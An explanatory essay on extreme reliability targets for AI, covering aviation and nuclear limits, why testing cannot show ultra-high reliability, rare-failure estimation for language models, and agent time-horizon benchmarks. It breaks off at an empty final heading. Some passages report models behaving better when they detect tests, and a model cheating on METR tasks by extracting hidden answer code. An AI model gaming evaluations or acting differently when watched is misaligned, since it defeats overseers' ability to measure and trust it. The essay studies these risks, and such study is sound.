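# When extreme reliability requirements should change what kind of AI system gets built

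## Reliability targets and the kinds of system compared

Reliability engineering studies how often systems fail and how designers can make failure rarer. With most products, an occasional failure is a nuisance that the maker can fix and learn from. But one bad failure of an airliner or nuclear reactor can kill hundreds of people or make a region uninhabitable, so designers of these systems work to numerical targets far stricter than those for ordinary software. Self-driving cars already use artificial intelligence where failures can be deadly, and some researchers expect advanced AI to create larger hazards than any earlier technology. Many of the most capable AI systems are general agents, which pursue goals across many kinds of task by choosing and taking their own actions. Whether a very strict target is a reason to build something other than a general agent depends first on what the target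 measures and where its number comes from.

### What counts as a failure

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the standard engineering definition of failure as a departure from the behaviour that a system's makers specified or that people implicitly expect of it. A train can fail safely, by breaking down and halting, which makes some passengers late, or unsafely, by crashing. The halted train is in a safe state, a condition that a system can always enter to avoid catastrophe. A shut-down reactor is also in a safe state. An airliner in mid-flight has no safe state available, which is part of the reason its requirements are so severe.

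A failure is catastrophic if its harm is too large or irreversible for anyone to treat it as a lesson for the next version. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly write that recovering and adapting after a failure is a sensible strategy for most new technology, but does not directly apply where the risks are existential or irreversible. AI companies use similar language. For example, one safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers outcomes with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects".

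Failing at a task is different from causing a catastrophe. A coding assistant that writes a program that does not run has failed at its task but hurt nobody. It could also complete its task perfectly but wipe a hospital's records in the process. So a benchmark score of 95 percent does not imply that one task in twenty ends in catastrophe, and catastrophe remains possible even with a score of 100 percent.

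Engineers express reliability in two main ways. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation or per action, and it suits a system that runs continuously, such as a flight computer. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails when it is needed, and it suits a protective system that is usually idle, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. Multiplying this probability by how often the system is needed gives the rate of unprotected emergencies. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands, then an emergency goes unprotected about once in 100,000 years. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety-related electronics on both scales. Its strictest level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands or one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, according to *Upper Bounds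 on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries.

People in computing often measure reliability in "nines". Five nines means 99.999 percent reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The count means little without a unit, such as time or flights. A website with five nines of uptime is down for about five minutes a year. If one flight in 100,000 crashed, there would be roughly one crash a day at present levels of air traffic.

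### Where the numbers come from

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. Under US guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole operational life of all airplanes of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby show how to turn this requirement into a number. The airplanes of a modern type make between 10^8 and 10^9 flights in total, each lasting about 90 minutes, so keeping the expected number of such failures below one requires a rate of about 10^-9 per flight hour.

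Milder failures have looser limits. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists the limits for each level of severity: 10^-3 to 10^-5 per flight hour for minor effects such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, 10^-5 to 10^-7 for major ones, 10^-7 to 10^-9 for hazardous ones, and below 10^-9 for catastrophic ones. The current guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to show compliance with the underlying regulation, and manufacturers may propose others.

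Nuclear regulators start from the yearly risk to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the British limits, under which a risk of death above 10^-4 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below 10^-6 is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. American regulators started from the rule that a plant should add less than 0.1 percent to people's existing risk of early or cancer death. In the forum post's table, that policy corresponds to one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years and one large release of radioactivity in 100,000 years. France and Russia allow a large release only once in 10 million years.

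There is no settled reliability target for self-driving cars. The United States has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles driven, so one death per billion miles, or around 10^-7 per hour, looks like a reasonable goal. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept it. They quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. By that reasoning, the cars might have to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Setting such a target requires a judgment about what the public will tolerate as well as a calculation based on exposure.

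Risk assessors usually multiply the severity of a harm by its probability, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. No probability above zero is then small enough, so the formula yields no target and someone has to choose one on other grounds.

### Limits proposed for advanced AI

The strictest yearly figure comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a report that grades AI companies on safety, Russell asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million. Russell described this as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors, but it is stricter than the reactor limits above, ten times stricter than even the French and Russian ones. A column by Tanit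 Koch on Russell's argument gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million per year, which is a hundred times higher than Russell's figure.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risk might call for "exceptional assurance" of about 10^-12, compared with 10^-9 for airliners. They call all such targets speculative, because the right value depends on how many systems are running, how people use them and what harm they can do. If 10^-12 is a rate per hour, a single system in constant use has a yearly risk of about 9 x 10^-9, almost exactly Russell's figure. A million copies would have a combined risk of nearly 1 percent a year.

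| Hazard | Stated limit | Chance per year, one unit in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, fatal accident (tenfold better than human drivers) | about 10^-7 per hour | 9 x 10^-4 |
| US reactor, core damage | 10^-4 per year | 10^-4 |
| Airliner, catastrophic failure | 10^-9 per flight hour | 9 x 10^-6 |
| UK reactor, death, "broadly acceptable" | 10^-6 per plant-year | 10^-6 |
| Advanced AI, existential harm (Bloomfield and Rushby) | 10^-12, read as per hour | 9 x 10^-9 |
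| Advanced AI, loss of control (Russell) | 10^-8 per year, for the whole risk | 10^-8 |

In *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a 2025 news report, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls on companies to calculate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system. He does not propose a limit for it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who put the odds that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at slightly less than one in three million.

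Governments and companies have not adopted probabilities like these. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, but neither definition specifies how likely such an event may be. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same severity threshold, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these are a proxy for risk and don't include likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds phrases such as "meaningful uplift" too vague for consistent enforcement, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic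 to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

The most detailed attempt to do so is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026). For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They estimate that to keep the added harm from a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, a company would have to restrict access to about 1.5 percent of the exposure that open commercial access creates. This implies roughly $67 billion of added harm a year with no restriction. The inputs are illustrative guesses, and the $1 billion limit comes from a legal figure for single incidents but is applied to a yearly total. They propose enhanced safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on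 a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero, a trigger that does not depend on the dollar figures.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses larger risk figures. It adopts a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government caps it, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 40 percent. These figures are inputs to a model, and nobody proposes 40 percent as an acceptable risk. People also disagree about who should set the acceptable level, though the 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set it alone.

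### How small risks add up

A limit per year says little to a designer until it becomes a limit per action. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set out the standard formula. Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing on each of n inputs. It gets through one input with probability 1 - p and through all of them with probability (1 - p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

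1 - (1 - p)^n

If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is about n times p when that product is small. With p at one in a thousand, the chance is 9.5 percent over 100 actions and 63 percent over 1,000.

Suppose that AI systems around the world take a billion consequential actions a day, and that society will tolerate one catastrophe in 1,000 years. Both figures are assumptions, picked because they are round. A thousand years contain about 365,000 days, and so about 3.65 x 10^14 actions. To expect only one catastrophe in that time, the probability per action must be about 2.7 x 10^-15, or between fourteen and fifteen nines of reliability. Even this target is lenient, because it leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe within the thousand years. Russell's limit of 10^-8 per year would lower the allowed probability to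 about 2.7 x 10^-20 per action.

Engineers have already had to design to failure budgets this small, though no feasible amount of testing can confirm that a system meets them. Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second and must have no more than a 10^-9 chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. They calculate that its chance of failure per input can be at most 2.78 x 10^-15. The two results nearly match by coincidence.

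The formula assumes that failures are independent. Failures in copies of one AI model are not, because the copies share the same flaws. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. The budget still holds, because expected failures add up whether or not they are independent, but long periods without failures are followed by many failures at once.

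The allowed failure rate also depends on how many actions are consequential. If only one in a million of those actions could lead to a catastrophe, the allowed failure rate for each dangerous action rises to 2.7 x 10^-9. A designer can therefore meet the same target either by making every action more reliable or by leaving the system fewer ways to do great harm.

### Does AI need stricter targets than anything before it?

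The forum essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that societies come to depend on useful things and find them hard to give up, and that these things then fail, as the potato did in Ireland. It adds that AI systems increasingly rely on one another too, in medicine, electricity supply, news and defence. It concludes that this dependence will be greater than any before it, so the reliability required of AI should also be greater.

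One commenter replied that the question is which things need many nines of reliability. Another pointed out that search engines are useful despite being extremely unreliable. Russell, who wants a very strict limit on loss of control, told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as the aviation ladder does. The first commenter seems right that a single figure for "AI" wouldn't work, since it would be far too strict for a film recommender and possibly too loose for a system that runs a power grid. But the essay is right that dependence changes the hazard. If a hospital can no longer work without a system, switching it off is no longer safe, and whoever sets the target has to account for that.

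### Five designs

If the hazard determines the reliability target, the choice of design matters, because different designs can do different kinds of harm. Each alternative to a general agent also gives up some useful work that the agent could do.

A general agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. One that writes software may read files, run commands, search the web and send messages, and nobody lists its possible actions in advance. This breadth makes the agent useful, but it also makes its hazards hard to list.

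A narrow tool, such as a program that marks suspicious areas on a breast scan, does one task with limited inputs, outputs and operating conditions. The case for its safety is that engineers can work through most of what might go wrong.

Some researchers propose building broadly capable AI systems without goals. A non-agentic predictor estimates what is true or likely, and its training does not reward it for the effects of its answers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose one such system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that a system without goals of its own has no reason to escape control.

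In a system with proven parts, engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what a component must or must never do. They then use formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the component meets the specification under stated assumptions. The proof usually doesn't cover the AI model itself.

A scaffold is ordinary software that divides a task, calls AI models on the parts, and combines or checks their outputs. No single call has to do the whole task, and a check can catch an error before the next step uses it.

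Real systems combine these kinds of system. A general agent may run inside a scaffold and behind a guardrail, which is a check that can block a proposed output or action before it takes effect. Engineers may have proved that guardrail correct. For self-driving cars, Bloomfield and Rushby would like a simple, conventionally engineered guard to monitor the driving AI, but the guard needs the positions of other cars, and detecting them often requires AI too. They propose putting a simpler or different guard behind the first, and continuing until the last guard contains no AI.

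## Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

A reliability target is of little use unless someone can tell whether a system meets it. For targets as strict as those in aviation, running the system and counting its failures would take too long. The rest of the evidence has to come from how engineers built the system, and some designs provide much more of it than others. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the standard version of the argument about testing in 1993, with aircraft software in mind.

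### How long the test would take

Software does not wear out, and a program that gives a wrong answer to some input will normally do so every time that input comes up. We can still speak of a failure rate because nobody knows when the next such input will arrive. Butler and Finelli therefore treat a program as a black box with a constant chance of failure per input, so that failures occur at random at a steady average rate.

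In a life test, engineers run n copies of a system under realistic conditions until they have seen r failures, and replace each copy that fails. If the mean time to failure is μ, the test should last about μr/n. A flight computer with a 10^-9 chance of failing in a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Even a test that stops at the first failure would then take this long:

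| Copies on test | Expected length of test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is weak evidence of the true failure rate, so a convincing test would have to last even longer. Fault-tolerant flight computers are also expensive, so projects can rarely afford to test more than ten.

### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

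Developers fix bugs as they find them, so a program usually fails less often as testing goes on. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it into the future. If the curve were trustworthy, developers could predict a tiny failure rate without waiting to observe it.

Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating failure rates for six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. On a logarithmic scale the rates lay roughly on a straight line, which reached the required rate of 2.78 x 10^-15 per input after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000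 to 680,000 years. The method therefore fails even on the generous assumption that the line stays straight.

Real projects show the same diminishing returns. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. Its estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing, and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds of testing. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and many of the remaining faults cause failures extremely rarely. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

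A fix can also introduce a new and possibly worse fault. For safety-critical software, Littlewood thinks the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. By that standard, a company that retrains its AI model every few months would have to restart this count each time.

### What a clean record supports

As before, a system that fails each trial with probability p gets through n independent trials with probability (1 - p)^n, which is close to e^(-np) when p is small. To find the highest failure probability that is still compatible with such a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

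e^(-np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that its failure probability is at most about 3/n. A system with a higher failure probability would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all n tests. For 99 percent confidence, the bound rises to ln(100)/n, or about 4.6/n.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists how much failure-free operation is needed to demonstrate the reliability levels in IEC 61508. Showing at 99 percent confidence that software fails at most once in 10,000 demands takes 46,000 demands without a failure. That is feasible, and Littlewood reports that testers did it for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. Showing a rate of at most 10^-8 failures per hour at the same confidence takes 460 million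 hours without a failure, or more than 50,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard itself recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

AI companies often report that a model showed no instances of some bad behaviour. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention one evaluation in which an OpenAI model, after training against covert misbehaviour, never misgraded in 2,800 runs. The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 930 runs. By the same rule, showing that a system meets the earlier budget of 2.7 x 10^-15 catastrophes per action would take about 10^15 actions without a catastrophe, or about 3,000 years at a billion actions a day. In general, 95 percent confidence requires a failure-free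 record three times as long as the period in which one failure would be tolerable.

A confidence level describes how a test would turn out over many repetitions. It doesn't give the chance that this system will survive the next thousand hours, which is what an operator wants to know. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that chance with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. They begin with an observer who finds every failure rate λ equally plausible. After t0 hours without failure, the observer weights each rate by e^(-λt0), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging the chance of lasting another t hours over these weights gives

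chance of surviving t more hours = t0 / (t0 + t)

If t equals t0, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of operation without failure therefore support a one-in-two chance of another thousand without failure, and only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of another million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also ask what an observer would have to believe before a test to be satisfied after it. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the test lasts only a thousand. An observer who ends up satisfied must already have given the system a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised that belief only to 50 percent, so nearly all of the observer's confidence came from before the test.

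### Evidence from the design

Other grounds for confidence in a system's reliability come mostly from how it was developed. The design may be simple, or differ only slightly from one with a long record. The same team may have succeeded before, or someone may have proved that the program does what its specification requires. Littlewood and Strigini find that none of these is enough on its own to support a claim of 10^-9. For instance, if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. Redundant programs help less than one might hope because they tend to fail on the same inputs, and a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which can be wrong.

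The argument from testing shows that nobody can justifiably believe a system meets an extreme target without strong evidence from its design. It does not show that a better design will meet the target, and a system without such evidence may still meet it. Littlewood notes that recent airliners had service records that supported the claims made for them in advance, while equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

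DO-178B, a guidance document that aviation regulators used for aircraft software, set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method gave results that deserved enough confidence. It recommended development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe a continuing dispute over this approach. Some engineers think that putting probabilities on design faults wastes resources and invites self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the same engineers want better development practices, and that any claim that one set of practices makes accidents rarer than another is already a claim about probability. That seems right, though it doesn't provide the numerical limit that DO-178B left out. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common reading of their earlier article as setting a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 on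 what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system, and they advise choosing designs with the collection of evidence in mind.

### Slow systems that engineers can test quickly

Butler and Finelli found that testing could work for one kind of system, those that receive inputs rarely, because a test rig can run the inputs faster than they arrive in use. Suppose the rig takes a tenth of a second per input. If the system receives ten inputs a second, the expected test for the 10^-9 mission still takes 1.14 million years, as before. With one input an hour it takes 32 years, with one a day about 1.3 years, and with one a month 16 days.

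The gain has two sources. A system that receives one input a day handles, on average, fewer than half an input in a ten-hour mission, so it can meet the target with a failure probability of about one in 400 million per input. The rig also runs more than two thousand years' worth of daily inputs each day. The 1.3 years is only the expected wait for one failure at the permitted rate. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take three times as long, about four years, which is still feasible.

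Butler and Finelli were wary of their own exception for slow systems. Designers cannot choose how often a system must take inputs, and an aircraft's flight controls need about ten a second or more. Slow systems usually do more computing per input, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic. A person or program must also check every answer.

Ladkin and Littlewood set out further conditions for the statistics to hold. The chance of failure must stay constant, testers must notice every failure, and nothing left over from one demand may affect the next. A reactor's shutdown system can come close to meeting these conditions because it acts rarely, returns to the same starting state after each demand and has a well-defined job. A general agent may take thousands of steps on one task, carrying its memory from each step to the next and reading web pages and messages that nobody could list in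 advance. Whether it did the right thing is often a matter of judgment. If designers can reduce the dangerous part of a job to an occasional decision with few inputs and a checkable answer, testing provides much stronger evidence of reliability.

The best reason to think that AI might be an exception is that many copies of a model can be tested at once. A million copies would run through 10^10 hours in a little over a year. Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests still leave doubt about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is trustworthy. For an agent, the simulation would have to include the people and computer systems that respond to its actions. A flaw in the simulation affects every copy, so running more copies does not reveal it.

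### Why learned models are harder to test

Every calculation so far assumes that the inputs in the test resemble those in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not just similar. For example, some industrial software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records leave it out because maintenance does not count as normal use. A new customer whose equipment occasionally sends that combination will see the software fail despite its perfect record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

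Those were ordinary programs, whose developers could at least read the code. A learned model gets its behaviour from training data, and its code does not show which features of an input affect its output. Distribution shift is therefore hard to rule out. It is also hard to avoid, because people find new uses for a model once they see what it can do, attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working, and driverless cars meet roads that their road tests did not include.

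Unlike a flight computer, a language model may receive text containing signs that it is being tested, such as invented company names or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the model behaves better when those signs are present, a test record without failures bounds its failure rate only in situations that look like tests. More trials of the same kind cannot fix this. Testers would need trials that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence about how the model works internally.

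### Estimating failures too rare to count

Counting failures directly takes a very large number of runs even at reliability levels well below aviation's targets. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within one in a million takes about 10 million runs. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so testers with access to those probabilities can learn something from a run even when nothing goes wrong.

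In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict what a model will do when far more people use it. A request that the model almost always refuses may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. They estimate this chance for each of up to 1,000 test requests and keep the ten highest values. Under extreme value theory, the highest value should, on a suitable scale, rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten values and extend it to estimate the highest chance among, say, 90,000 requests.

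Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, which is the more worrying error. The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to billions of requests, but checking this would take billions of requests. They also assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, which leaves out attackers who adapt to the model.

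Another approach, importance sampling, makes the failure more common, counts it, and then corrects for the change. If an altered model produces a certain harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the original, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method by adjusting a model's internal activity to make the model less safe. The method can estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 with 500 samples.

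Kim and colleagues gave three models school mathematics problems with varying names and numbers, and found that errors clustered on a few values. On one problem about coloured golf balls, 82 percent of one model's errors occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. Concentrating the tests on such values cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. However, they had to leave out the combinations of model and problem that produced too few errors to study, which are the ones most like a highly reliable system.

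To estimate lower failure rates, Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training. They shift the trained model's token probabilities back toward their values before the training, and then further in the same direction, until the failure is frequent. From about 1,000 checked runs of this altered model, they estimate how fast the failure rate falls as the shift is reversed. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to a few in 100,000. One was only about an eighth of the true rate. On another task, importance sampling gave an estimate more than 60 times too low, because the altered model did not produce the kinds of faulty program that the unaltered model occasionally wrote. All these tests used one fairly small model and short pieces of code.

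The lowest estimates, down to 10^-9, come from *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). They retrain a copy of the model to make an event likely, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. For events rarer than 10^-7 on the smaller of their two models, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen token in a short continuation of a fixed prompt, so they could check their estimates by calculating the true probability from the model's token probabilities. That check isn't available for the probability that an agent deletes a company's database. Yang and colleagues also warn that their diagnostics can look good while the copy misses entire ways the event could happen.

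Overestimating how likely a failure is may cause a false alarm, while underestimating it can hide a real failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring estimation methods that can penalise one kind of error more heavily than the other.

These methods have extended measurement by several orders of magnitude, and for a specific, well-described failure they are much better than reporting zero observed failures. But they still fall far short of 10^-15 per action, and each depends on an assumption that testers can usually check only where failures are frequent enough to count. Butler and Finelli similarly warned that a reliability model's accuracy at moderate failure rates gives little reason to expect accuracy at extreme ones. Testers also need a description of a failure before they can estimate its rate, and failures are much easier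 to describe for a narrow tool than for a general agent.

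## The failure record of general agents and the case for them

Companies keep building general agents despite these difficulties, because no other kind of AI system can do as much. Anyone who proposes a different design has to weigh that usefulness against the agents' record of failure.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported 2.5 percent for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, but the model's work still fell short on nearly three in five projects.

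METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do, using a method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled professionals take on each task, usually in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Agents then attempt each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

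In March 2025 the best model had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. About a year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the newest models to fail, and it came to treat any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

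### From half the time to almost always

A 50 percent success rate would be unacceptable in dangerous work, but METR does not report a time horizon for 99 percent success. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Estimates for higher success rates therefore depend on a model of how success declines as tasks get longer.

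The simplest such model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. Its chance of success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50 percent horizon is its half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete only a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days. If T50 is the 50 percent horizon, the task length that the agent completes with probability p is

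T_p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For a success rate of 99.9 percent, ln(p) is about -0.001 and ln(0.5) is about -0.693, so the task length is about 1/693 of T50. An agent that completes half of all 24-hour tasks would reach 99.9 percent only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. Each additional nine of reliability divides that length by ten.

Ord also used the model to estimate that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99.9 percent horizon would reach any given length about six years after the 50 percent horizon did. The delay is that long because closing a 693-fold gap takes between nine and ten doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, the faster rate that Newsroom America reports, the delay would be a little over three years.

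Newer analysis suggests that the chance of failure is not constant. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

chance of success on a task of length t = e^(-(λt)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall level of failure, and κ controls how the chance of failure changes during the task. If κ is 1, the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepts the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Compared with the constant-hazard model's predictions, agents do better on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon and worse on shorter ones. Agents can reach high reliability only on shorter tasks, so the correction makes the outlook for high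 reliability worse.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another alternative that fits about as well as the constant-hazard model. It treats each attempt as a contest between agent and task, like a chess game between two rated players. The agent's chance of success is then T50 / (T50 + t). The three models give very different answers for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours:

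| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Contest | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 75 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 86 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

At 80 percent the answers are within about a factor of two, but at 99.9 percent they differ by a factor of nearly 80. METR's data are not enough to determine which is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's own and found that each fitted better for seven models. The curves differ mainly at the extremes, and telling them apart there would take more than 10,000 tasks. The seconds in the table are also unreliable as literal estimates. With κ at 0.37, a person who completed half of all 24-hour tasks would reach 99.9 percent only on tasks of about two milliseconds, which is absurd. Ord seems right to call the horizons at 99 percent "deeply uncertain".

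The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Shortening a task within that range may therefore gain very little reliability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress is thus much better established than the level agents have reached.

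### Accuracy and consistency

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails at random or always fails the same tasks. METR reports both patterns for GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator could learn to avoid giving the agent tasks it always fails. Tasks with mixed results are a bigger problem, because one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Even succeeding every time is limited evidence of reliability, since six successes in six runs show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of failure is below about 39 percent.

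Hamilton's two parameters are another way to separate reliability from general ability. Newer and larger models have a much lower λ, so they fail less overall, but κ shows no clear relation to model size. The data are limited, so Hamilton only tentatively suggests that people are better than AI models at correcting errors as they go. Ord had already described a different possible cause, which is that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. The average over all tasks would then show a falling chance of failure even if the chance were constant within each task. GPT-5's results fit this explanation because they differ widely between tasks of similar length.

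These figures measure task failure, not catastrophe, so the two-minute figure in Ord's model does not mean that an agent causes a disaster in one in every thousand two-minute tasks.

A high success rate can also hide bad behaviour. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these figures robust. A test that checks only the final answer can count cheating as success, but an agent that can act on the outside world may do more harm by using forbidden methods than by failing.

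### Agents that entered real systems in 2026

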